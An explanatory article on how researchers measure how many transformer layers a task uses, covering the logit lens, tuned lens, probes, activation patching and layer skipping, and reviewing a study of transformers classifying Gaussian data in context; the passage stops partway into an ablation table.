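# Do Different Tasks Use Different Numbers of Layers in a Transformer?

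## What does it mean for a task to use more layers?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, passes every input through the same fixed stack of layers. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small transformers to sort data points into two classes from labelled examples. They concluded that the model "adapts its circuit depth to the task geometry" rather than using one universal algorithm. The model's decision could be read from an earlier layer when the best boundary between the classes was flat than when it was curved.

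Whether that amounts to "using more layers" depends on what the phrase means, and it has several meanings that come apart in practice.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through its layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

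A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feedforward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, and then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. The feedforward block applies the same nonlinear function to every position separately, so it can transform what a position already holds but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. (Usage varies: Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also call each of the two blocks a layer by itself.)

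A layer does not replace the vectors that come in. It computes something from them and adds the result:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ stands for the vectors before layer $l$, $f_l$ for everything that layer $l$ computes, and $h_l$ for the vectors afterwards. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. For a stack of $L$ layers, applying the rule over and over gives

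$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1})$$

so the final state is the starting vector plus one contribution from each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write out the same sum with the attention and feedforward contributions listed separately. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix. This yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

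Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an early layer's contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Layer 40 can therefore use the output of layer 3 directly. A layer can also leave the stream almost unchanged by adding very little to it.

The plain sum described above is exact for transformers that normalise (rescale) the input to each block. Chaudhry and Gadkari's network instead normalises the whole stream after each addition, so the sum is only an approximation for their model.

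### Learning from the prompt, and circuits

Much of the debate concerns in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from its prompt. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, heavy →", a capable language model continues with "light". The three example pairs alone determine the task. Mazzawi and Wunder (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe in-context learning as learning new patterns from examples in the prompt with no weight update, even when the patterns never occurred in training. Sia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* that the network has to first identify the task from the context and then carry it out.

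A circuit is a set of components in a network, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, and the connections between them that together carry out a given computation. The best-known example completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the circuit predicts B. A head in one layer copies the identity of each token into the next position. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, then attends to the position where that copied identity matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. The later head uses the earlier head's output, so the two cannot be in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

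This suggests that a natural reading of "circuit depth" is the length of the longest chain of components in which each one needs the previous one's output. Chaudhry and Gadkari don't formally define the phrase.

### Every input runs through the whole stack

A standard transformer runs every input through all of its layers. In GPT-3, the prompt "heavy →" goes through all 96 layers, and so does a hard algebra problem. A task can only "use fewer layers" in the sense that the later layers add little to the model's prediction.

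The sum above makes this more precise. Let $a$ and $b$ be two candidate answers, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of the output matrix that produce their scores. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the lead of $a$ over $b$ is

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h_L = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (w_a - w_b)\cdot f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Each layer adds one term to the margin between $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is ahead after layer 7 and the remaining terms are too small to reverse that, the choice was settled by layer 7, and the later layers only changed the size of the margin.

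A layer whose term is small or even zero can still be necessary, because a later layer may use its output. In the induction circuit, for example, the earlier head stores each token's predecessor, which affects the score of B only when the later head uses that information.

### Required, decoding and causal depth

**Required depth** is the smallest number of layers with which a transformer of a given kind can solve a task. It is a property of the task and the class of networks, not of any single trained network. Some tasks require no layers, since a transformer with none can still predict the next token from the current one. That is enough to put "Obama" after "Barack", in an example from Elhage and colleagues. Completing a repeated pattern takes more. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do it only if it is exponentially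 larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be, so the task requires two layers only if size is limited. Training experiments can show that two layers are enough, but they can't show that one is too few, because a one-layer network that fails may simply have trained badly.

**Decoding depth** is the earliest layer from which a researcher can read the answer out of the residual stream by a stated method. The most common method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to an intermediate layer. Decoding depth depends on the particular trained network and on what the researcher tries to read. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the correct label outscored the incorrect one after only a few layers, but the labels as a group overtook unrelated tokens much later. Decoding depth is therefore smaller when the researcher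 asks which of the two labels is ahead than when the researcher asks what the model would output next.

**Causal depth** is the range of layers at which an intervention on the task's information changes the answer. A researcher might replace an internal activation with one from another run (activation patching), or block the flow of information. Sia and colleagues blocked it in translation tasks by cutting off all attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onward. If the model still translates when the cut starts at layer 20, the later positions already held the necessary information from them by that layer.

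An invented case shows how far apart these can lie. Imagine a 12-layer network that answers the "heavy →" prompt correctly.

- Suppose that a two-layer transformer can do the same task and that no one-layer transformer of comparable size can. The required depth is 2.
- The logit lens, applied at the last position, first ranks "light" on top after layer 9. The decoding depth is 9.
- Cutting off attention to the example pairs ruins the answer if the cut starts anywhere from layer 1 to layer 5, and has no effect if it starts later. With respect to the examples, the causal depth is layers 1 to 5.

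These results are consistent with each other. By layer 5, the last position holds a summary of the task, something like "give the opposite". Layers 6 to 9 apply it to "heavy", and layers 10 to 12 barely change the ranking. Intervening on the word "heavy" might give yet another range. One could reasonably say this task uses two, five or nine layers, depending on the measure. But measuring one task by its decoding depth and another by its causal depth can't show that the second uses more layers.

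Real networks show the same kind of gap. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. The model treats patches of an image as its tokens and gives its answer from an extra summary token. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to recover the count, and they also transplanted activations between images with different counts. For the summary token, the classifier's accuracy rose above 90% in the middle layers, but transplanting the token changed the model's answer only in the final layers. For the tokens covering the shapes, a middle-layer transplant from a two-shape image could change the answer for a one-shape image from 1 to 2, even though the classifier recovered the count poorly there. In the final layers, the classifier recovered the count well from these tokens, but transplanting them had no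 effect. Huang and Chang saw this pattern across 20 image pairs, all with one trained model and very simple pictures, so their results show that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

Models that process text also show a gap between what a classifier can read from their activations and what drives their behaviour. In Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model that handles both text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a classifier had perfect accuracy at every layer, so its accuracy could not have singled out layer 5, where intervention had its largest effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features of a language model that lined up best with a classifier separating true from false statements were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

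### Comparing tasks, and comparing networks

Even when studies use the same measure of depth, they can differ in what they compare, and papers often conflate three study designs.

Suppose a researcher trains two networks, one on each task, and finds that the answer emerges in a later layer in one of them. This would show that training produces different solutions for different tasks, but not that a network adapts its depth, because each network was trained on only one task. Chaudhry and Gadkari list a separate training accuracy for each task, which suggests that they used this design, though they don't say so explicitly.

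Comparing networks of different sizes also requires choosing between counting the layers used and measuring their share of the total. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied a family of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the number of layers doing substantial work rose with model size, while their share of the total stayed about the same.

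The alternative is to keep one trained network and change the task. Hu, Zhou and Zhang did this too, using everyday language understanding, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Because the weights stay fixed, any difference in depth must come from the input. But these tasks also differ in vocabulary, prompt length and answer format, and any of these could change the layer at which the answer appears.

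A tighter design keeps the network and task fixed and varies only the difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used short stories about families. In an easy story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must give Elizabeth's relation to Michael. Harder stories in the main tests chain up to ten relations. Every story ends with the same phrasing and requires a one-token answer. Harder stories are longer, so the control is not perfect, but it removes most other differences.

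Adaptive depth use means that a single trained network relies on more layers for some tasks or inputs than for others, so only the designs that stay within one network can test it. Curth and colleagues define it more narrowly, as relying on more layers for harder tasks. The broader definition also covers differences in depth between equally difficult tasks that call for different kinds of computation, which is closer to what "task geometry" suggests.

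All of this concerns ordinary transformers, which always run to the last layer. Other models can vary their depth. The model in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2020) can output its prediction at different layers, and it matched a well-tuned standard model on German–English translation with less than a quarter of the decoder layers. Looped transformers, such as those in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and the user chooses the number of repetitions when running the model.

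## How is the depth that a task uses measured?

Every input passes through all of a transformer's layers, so researchers have to work out from the network's activations or weights which layers mattered for a task. Some methods only read the network's internal state, while others change it and record the effect on the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose browser tool *PatchLens* lets non-experts try both kinds, describe the difference as one between what a model represents and what it uses. Reading methods can give a decoding depth, but measuring causal depth requires an intervention, and neither kind of method gives required depth.

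### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post. It takes the residual stream $h_l$ after layer $l$, usually at the position where the model will give its answer, and passes it through the model's final normalisation $LN$ and output matrix $W_U$:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W_U\, LN(h_l))$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so the logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Reading a layer this way amounts to setting everything that the later layers add to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector whatever the input, the network may rely on that constant, which the logit lens leaves out.

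In some models the lens hardly works. Belrose and colleagues found that in the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model of one family differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens is least reliable at early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that rare tokens dominated its early predictions, and attributed this to the lens failing to decode those layers.

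A bigger problem for measuring depth is that the residual stream may contain the answer in directions that the output matrix does not convert into token scores. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked language models questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the correct digit typically ranked around 55,000th in the vocabulary even at the last layer. Yet a linear readout trained on the activations recovered the count almost perfectly. The directions that held the count were nearly perpendicular to the output matrix rows used to score digits.

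Garcia trained that readout on an average over the tokens that mention the animals, so Garcia had already picked out the items to count. The near-perfect figure therefore overstates how much information about the count was available at the position that gives the answer. But some of that information had reached the position, since retraining only the nine digit rows of the output matrix raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits.

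When an answer first appears in the lens's output at a late layer, the network may have computed it there, or computed it earlier and only later moved it into the directions that the output matrix uses. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that something close to the second happens in the task with a curved boundary, where the early layers use directions perpendicular to the final readout to build up the quantity that decides the answer.

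Their version of the lens also differs from the usual one because their network outputs a single score instead of a distribution over words. They therefore correlated each layer's readout with the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable a data point is under one class than under the other. The lens suits their network less well because it is designed mainly for networks that normalise the input to each block, as Belrose and colleagues note.

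A correct answer that the lens reads at an intermediate layer can also disappear by the final layer. Curth and colleagues saw this in Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, on their longest family stories. The correct relation ranked first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect this happened partly because later training taught the model to expect a particular prompt format. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes a similar loss in five models that handle text, images and sound. The correct answer was readable at intermediate layers but faded before the output. The right answer can therefore first appear well before the layer at which the prediction settles, so researchers have to choose which of the two layers to measure.

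### The tuned lens and prediction depth

Belrose and colleagues proposed to correct the mismatch between layers by learning a translation for each one:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W_U\, LN(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

The matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are the only new parameters. The researcher freezes the model, runs ordinary text through it, and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the readout at layer $l$ is as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the training target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training does not reward the lens for adding facts that the model lacks.

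The choice of lens can change the measured depth by several layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes the pair "best → worst". With the logit lens, the relevant components appeared only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they appeared six layers earlier. Comparisons between inputs can depend less on the lens than absolute depths do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared how late the readout converges for rare and common tokens in five models. It converged later for rare tokens under both lenses, and the gap under the tuned lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the gap under the logit lens.

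However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so at an early layer it may show an answer that the later layers still have to produce. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned translation can hide intermediate steps, and cite evidence that it skips them more than the logit lens does. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close the stream was to a state that the model could already decode into the answer, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the stream will become.

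Belrose and colleagues also used their lens to measure the prediction depth of each input, which is the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. For example, if the top tokens after successive layers of a six-layer model are "the", "dark", "light", "dark", "light" and "light", the prediction depth is 5, even though "light" first ranked top after layer 3.

To check whether prediction depth tracks difficulty, they compared it with how early in training the model had learned each example. Using 143 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, an open model, they recorded the training step after which the model's answer to each question no longer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between this step and prediction depth for each of eleven multiple-choice tasks. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens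 gave a lower correlation on eight of the eleven tasks, including two where it was negative (−0.10 and −0.34).

That supports using prediction depth to rank examples within a task, but not comparing the average depths of two tasks, because every correlation was computed within a single task. Prediction depth also ignores whether the settled answer is right. On LogiQA, one of the eleven, the model's accuracy was 21.4%, so for most examples the prediction depth is the layer at which the model settled on a wrong answer.

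### Linear probes

A linear probe does without the output matrix. The researcher collects activations at layer $l$ for many inputs, labels each input with some property, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_l + b)$$

where $g$ is the softmax for categories and nothing at all for numbers. Repeating this at every layer gives a decoding depth: the earliest layer at which the probe does well on inputs it has not seen. Probes can also look for intermediate results, such as a running total, that correspond to no output token. In three of the models in *Senses Wide Shut*, the logit lens picked up almost nothing at any layer, while probes recovered the signal in question with 83 to 99% accuracy.

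Because a probe can search in any direction, it may pick up information that the network no longer uses, as in Huang and Chang's shape-counting model, or succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as Barez and colleagues explain. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher retrains the probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the network represents the property.

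A nonlinear probe brings a further risk because it can do the computation itself. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's curved task, the answer depends on the squared length of the data point. A small nonlinear probe could compute this from the raw input, before the first layer, and the measured depth would then be zero. A linear probe can't square its inputs, so its success would be stronger evidence that the transformer did the computation.

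Finding out whether the network uses what the probe found takes an intervention. For a property with two values, the probe defines a single direction $w$ in the stream. Amnesic probing removes that direction from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and lets the network carry on from $\tilde{h}$. If performance drops sharply, the network probably relied on the information, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If performance holds up, the question stays open, because the network may keep a second copy elsewhere.

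Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, checked their probes in another way. They trained small transformers on problems in which a fixed nonlinear function transforms each input, and a linear rule that changes with every prompt turns the result into a label. Their probes suggested that the lower layers computed the transformation and the upper layers fitted the linear rule. They then detached the upper layers and fed them purely linear problems through a newly trained input map. The upper layers solved these almost as well as possible. This is good evidence that the upper layers can fit a linear rule, but somewhat weaker evidence that they do so inside the full network.

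### Output-value alignment

Chaudhry and Gadkari's second method looks at weights. When an attention head attends to a token with vector $x$, written as a row, it adds a multiple of $x W_V W_O$ to the stream. The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head takes from the token, and $W_O$ determines where in the stream it goes. A researcher can compare the direction of this addition with the direction $u$ that raises the score of the answer:

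$$\cos\theta = \frac{x W_V W_O \cdot u}{\|x W_V W_O\|\,\|u\|}$$

A value near 1 or −1 means that the head directly raises or lowers the score. A value near 0 means that the head's output does not directly affect the answer. Exact zeros are rare, since two random directions in 128 dimensions, the width of Chaudhry and Gadkari's network, typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value. If strong alignment first appears in layer 2, one might conclude that the decision starts there.

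But the matrices do not show how strongly the head attends to anything on a given input, and they leave out the feedforward blocks. More importantly, the cosine measures only direct effects. The earlier head in the induction circuit would score close to zero, even though the circuit fails without it. So a low score in an early layer does not show whether the task needs that head.

### Activation patching

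Activation patching changes the network's state, so it can measure causal depth. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

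Curth and colleagues turn the shift into a recovery score. Run $a$ is the original story and run $b$ the same story with one family relation changed. Let $D$ be the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer that the model gives after the change. They patch an activation from $a$ into $b$ and compute

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_b}{D_a - D_b}\right)$$

Suppose the original answer leads by 3 points in run $a$ and trails by 2 in run $b$. If it leads by 1 after the patch, then $R = (1+2)/(3+2) = 0.6$. A score of 1 means the patch completely restored the original preference, and a score of 0 means it did not help.

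The position of the patch matters as much as the layer. A high score at the changed word means that this position still holds information that has not yet reached other positions. A high score at the last position means that all the relevant information has already arrived there. The score is 1 by construction for a patch at the changed word before the first layer and for a patch at the last position after the final layer. The interesting layers are those where the score at the changed word falls and the score at the last position rises.

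A patch copies the whole vector, including anything else that differs between the two runs. If the information is spread across several tokens, patching one of them may restore little even though the answer depends on all of them. Setting negative scores to zero also makes random noise raise the average.

The score also has a selection problem. It makes sense only if changing the relation changes the model's prediction, so Curth and colleagues kept only the stories where it did. For some models and chain lengths, they found fewer than the 30 stories they wanted. If predictions change less often on hard stories, the hard sample is more heavily selected than the easy one.

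### Skipping layers

A blunter intervention removes a layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skip layer $s$ by setting $h_s = h_{s-1}$ and let the rest of the network run. They record how much the output probabilities change. They also record how much each later layer $l$ changes what it adds,

$$\frac{\|f_l(h_{l-1}) - f_l(\bar{h}_{l-1})\|}{\|f_l(h_{l-1})\|}$$

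where $\bar{h}$ is the stream in the run with the missing layer. They take the largest value over tokens and prompts instead of the average, because a network might need some of its late layers only rarely.

The outcome depends on which tokens the researcher looks at. In one variant, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, most layers in the second half had almost no effect of this kind, although they still mattered for the prediction at the current token. The same late layer can count as unused on one measure and as important on the other. (Most of these experiments used ten arithmetic word problems, which is a small sample.)

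Unlike patching, which tests where the task's information is, skipping tests whether the network can work without a particular layer. The network may need that layer for something unrelated to the task, such as combining the tokens that make up a single word. Skipping it also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The damage therefore means little until the researcher compares it with the damage on another task. A small effect is ambiguous too, because if two layers do the same job, removing either one alone may do little damage.

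Csordás and colleagues also used a gentler variant, residual erasure, that comes closer to measuring causal depth. It replaces one token's vector at a chosen layer with an average vector. The last layer at which this still changes the answer is the last at which the network needs that token.

### The size and direction of each update

The metrics that take the least compute need only one run of the model and no training. For each layer, researchers compute the size of the layer's addition relative to the residual stream, $\|f_l(h_{l-1})\| / \|h_{l-1}\|$, and the cosine between the addition and the stream. In the usual interpretation, which Csordás and colleagues set out, a cosine near zero means the layer writes new information, a negative cosine means it erases existing information, and a positive cosine means it strengthens existing information.

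Neither number is a depth in any of the three senses. The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so a late layer's relative contribution is smaller than an early layer's even if their outputs are equally large. The cosine also combines everything a layer does into one number. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, if a layer erases one feature and writes another, the new feature doesn't show up in the cosine.

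The underlying difficulty is that a layer's update can be small and still affect the answer. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 2. If that vector points along the difference between the output rows of the two leading answers, it can reverse their order.

*Skip-It?* (2025), a study of layer skipping in models that handle images and text, formally defines two kinds of redundancy. A layer is geometrically redundant if the stream hardly changes direction across it, and functionally redundant if removing it leaves performance unchanged. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) tested how well geometric redundancy predicts functional redundancy by comparing a cosine-based ranking of layers with the drop in performance after removing each one. The cosine-based ranking was wrong about a layer's relevance in 93.8%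 of cases. In the OLMo model, for example, layer 16 barely changed the stream, but removing it hurt performance substantially. The paper attributes such cases to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small early change.

### From a curve to a single depth

Most of these methods produce a curve over layers, and a comparison of tasks needs one number per task. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang set three cut-offs:

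- the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the distance between the logit-lens distribution and the final one falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens's five top tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

These rules gave depths of 43, 60 and 61 for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on everyday language questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second rule gave 20 on the language questions, 24 on competition mathematics and 1 on school arithmetic. The model is unlikely to have finished school arithmetic after one layer, and the third rule gave 23 for the same case. Hu, Zhou and Zhang themselves call the lens-based metrics somewhat unstable.

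Averaging over tokens can hide a difference in depth between tasks. For example, two tasks might each have 200-token answers in which 190 tokens are routine words and symbols that settle at layer 10. The other ten tokens contain the reasoning, and they settle at layer 14 in the easy task and layer 24 in the hard one. The averages are 10.2 and 10.7, which differ by only half a layer even though the reasoning tokens differ by ten. Curth and colleagues restricted their study to one-token answers partly because earlier studies had averaged over whole answers.

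### Three depths for one task

An invented four-layer network shows how the main methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The prompt is again the list of opposites ending with "heavy →", where the correct answer is "light". Patching also uses a second prompt, which lists pairs of synonyms instead, and the network answers it with "weighty". The lead of "light" over "weighty" is 3.0 on the first prompt and −2.0 on the second. The example ignores the final normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple.

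| Layer | Lead of "light" under the logit lens after this layer | Recovery score when patching the last position after this layer | Final lead of "light" if this layer is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.00 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.90 | −1.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.00 | −0.2 |

With the lens, "light" takes the lead only after layer 4, so the decoding depth is 4. Patching gives a depth of 2 because, by layer 2, the last position already contains nearly all the information needed from the example pairs. The final lead after that patch is 2.5. Skipping gives a count of 3, since the network fails without layer 1, 2 or 4 but still succeeds without layer 3.

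These results fit a mechanism in which layer 1 works out, at the positions of the example pairs, how the words in each pair are related, layer 2 moves a summary to the last position, and layer 4 applies the summary to "heavy". Layer 3 adds 0.4 to the lead, which doesn't change the outcome. But if layer 3 also wrote a lot of information unrelated to this choice, the update-size metric could rank it highest.

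### What a sound test of adaptive depth use needs

A test of adaptive depth use should compare tasks on the same network, using prompts matched in length, vocabulary and answer format, preferably with one-token answers. Accuracy should also match across tasks, or the researcher should compare only the examples that the model gets right, because a wrong guess can settle at an early layer. The researcher should choose the cut-off for counting a prediction as settled before looking at the curves.

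The intervention can then test a prediction based on the readout. Suppose both lenses show the answer settling at layer 10 of a 24-layer network on the easy task and at layer 16 on the hard one. If the network uses more layers for the hard task, skipping layers 11 to 16 at the answer position should spoil the hard answers and leave most of the easy ones intact. If skipping them spoils both, either the easy task also needed those layers or the skipping did general damage, and patching can help to tell which. If it spoils neither, the late readout on the hard task probably reflects when the answer became readable, not when the network computed it.

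Curth and colleagues come close to this design. They apply both a lens and patching to the same networks, but they patch single tokens and do not remove blocks of layers. Chaudhry and Gadkari used the logit lens and output-value alignment, which do not intervene on the network. They call their evidence correlational and leave causal interventions to future work.

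## What did the experiment behind the claim find?

Chaudhry and Gadkari used classification problems whose best possible answer can be found with a short calculation, so they had an exact answer to look for inside the network.

In each problem, the network receives 32 labelled data points and one unlabelled query, and has to predict the query's label. Each point is a list of 16 numbers, and each label is 0 or 1. The parameters of the two classes change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer the boundary between them from the 32 examples instead of memorising it.

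### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose someone knows exactly how each class generates its points. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the probability densities of a point $x$ under class 1 and class 0. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

It is positive when class 1 makes the point more probable and negative when class 0 does. A value of 1.1 means the point is about three times as probable under class 1.

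The likelihood-ratio test chooses class 1 whenever $\Lambda$ exceeds a cut-off. If the classes are equally common and the cut-off is zero, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more true cases.

Researchers who generate the data know the hidden parameters, so they can compute $\Lambda$ for every query. They can then check whether the network's score has the right sign and how closely it follows $\Lambda$.

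### Task A: two clouds with different centres

In Task A, each class is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Class 1 is centred at $k + \mu$ and class 0 at $k - \mu$. The vector $\mu$ has length 1 and a random direction. The vector $k$ shifts both classes together and has a standard deviation of 3 in each coordinate.

The log density of such a cloud with centre $m$ is $-\frac{1}{2}\|x-m\|^2$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for both classes, so it cancels:

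$$\Lambda_A(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|(x-k)-\mu\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|(x-k)+\mu\|^2 = 2\mu\cdot(x-k)$$

Multiplying out the squares leaves only the cross terms. The result is linear in $x$, so the boundary between the classes is flat. It passes through $k$ at right angles to $\mu$.

In a two-dimensional case with $\mu = (0.6, 0.8)$, $k = (-3, 1)$ and a query at $x = (-2, 1)$, we get $x - k = (1, 0)$ and $\Lambda_A = 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. So the query is about 3.3 times as probable under class 1 as under the other class. Someone who forgot to subtract $k$ would get $2\mu\cdot x = -0.8$ and choose the wrong class.

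In the actual task, a rule that used the exact $\mu$ but ignored $k$ would be right only about 62% of the time. The network therefore has to use the examples to estimate both the midpoint between the clouds and the direction that separates them.

### Task B: two clouds with different widths

In Task B, both clouds have their centre at zero and differ only in spread. Each class has its own standard deviation, $\sigma_0$ or $\sigma_1$, which varies between 0.5 and 3. In $d$ dimensions, the log density for standard deviation $\sigma$ is

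$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Subtracting the class 0 version from the class 1 version gives

$$\Lambda_B(x) = d\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right)$$

Only the query's squared length matters, so the boundary is a sphere around zero. For $d = 2$, $\sigma_0 = 1$, $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\|x\|^2 = 4$, the first term is $2\log 0.5 \approx -1.39$ and the second is $\frac{1}{2}\times 4 \times 0.75 = 1.5$. The sum is about 0.11, so the query is only slightly more probable under class 1. The boundary here is a circle of radius 1.92, and the query lies just outside it, at distance 2 from zero.

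The wider class varies from prompt to prompt, and it determines which side of the sphere belongs to class 1. A long query is more likely to belong to class 1 in about half of the prompts and to class 0 in the rest.

The two tasks require nearly opposite information about the query. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) proves this for a closely related pair of problems. When two clouds of points have equal width and their centres are equally far from zero, a rule that uses only a point's length does no better than guessing which cloud it came from. Length is all the rule needs when both centres are at zero and the widths differ. Task A fits the first case once $k$ is subtracted.

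### How well did the networks do?

Chaudhry and Gadkari used a transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It adds each input and its label into one token, and every token can attend to every other. They compared its accuracy with that of an oracle, which applies the likelihood-ratio test with the true hidden parameters.

| Task | Oracle accuracy | Network accuracy | Correlation of the network's output with $\Lambda$ |
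|---|---|---|---|
| A (different centres) | 84.6% | 78.3% | 0.86 |
| B (different widths) | 84.0% | 83.0% | 0.60 |

The network nearly matches the oracle on Task B but is more than six points behind on Task A. This does not mean that Task A requires a harder computation, because the oracle knows the hidden parameters and the network has to estimate them. Task B has two unknown widths, and each example provides 16 coordinates for estimating one of them. In Task A, the network has to estimate two 16-dimensional vectors from the same 32 examples.

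A standard formula gives the size of this handicap. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) gives the lowest possible error for two Gaussian classes of the same shape as $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres in units of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Task A, $\Delta = 2$, so the best possible accuracy is 84.1%, which agrees with the measured oracle.

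Replacing the true centres with the averages of 16 examples per class adds noise to the estimated direction in all 16 dimensions, and expected accuracy falls to about 79%. This simple estimator's scores would correlate with the true ratio at about 0.88. The network's results, 78.3% and 0.86, are close to these, so most of its shortfall probably comes from having only 32 examples.

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) makes that plausible by proving that a simplified transformer needs close to the fewest possible examples on a similar family of Gaussian problems. But one of Chaudhry and Gadkari's results fits less well. When they gave the network more examples, which should raise the achievable accuracy, it averaged 75.9%. The uncertainty was large (±4.3 points), so some training runs may have gone badly.

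### Larger shifts

The correct rule for Task A subtracts $k$, so the size of the shift should not matter. To test whether the network had learned that rule, Chaudhry and Gadkari tripled the standard deviation of $k$ from 3 to 9 without retraining. Accuracy fell to 64.7%, and the correlation with the true ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

The network still removes much of the shift. A rule that knew $\mu$ but ignored $k$ would score only about 54% here. But the network's method works properly only for shifts of roughly the same size as those in its training data, so the researchers describe it as a local approximation to the likelihood ratio. The network's normalisation may contribute to this limit, because it rescales each vector, and a larger shift then makes the difference between the classes relatively smaller.

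### What the ablations show

Chaudhry and Gadkari also trained altered versions of the network on Task A, and altered the data:

| Change | Accuracy on Task A |
|---|---|
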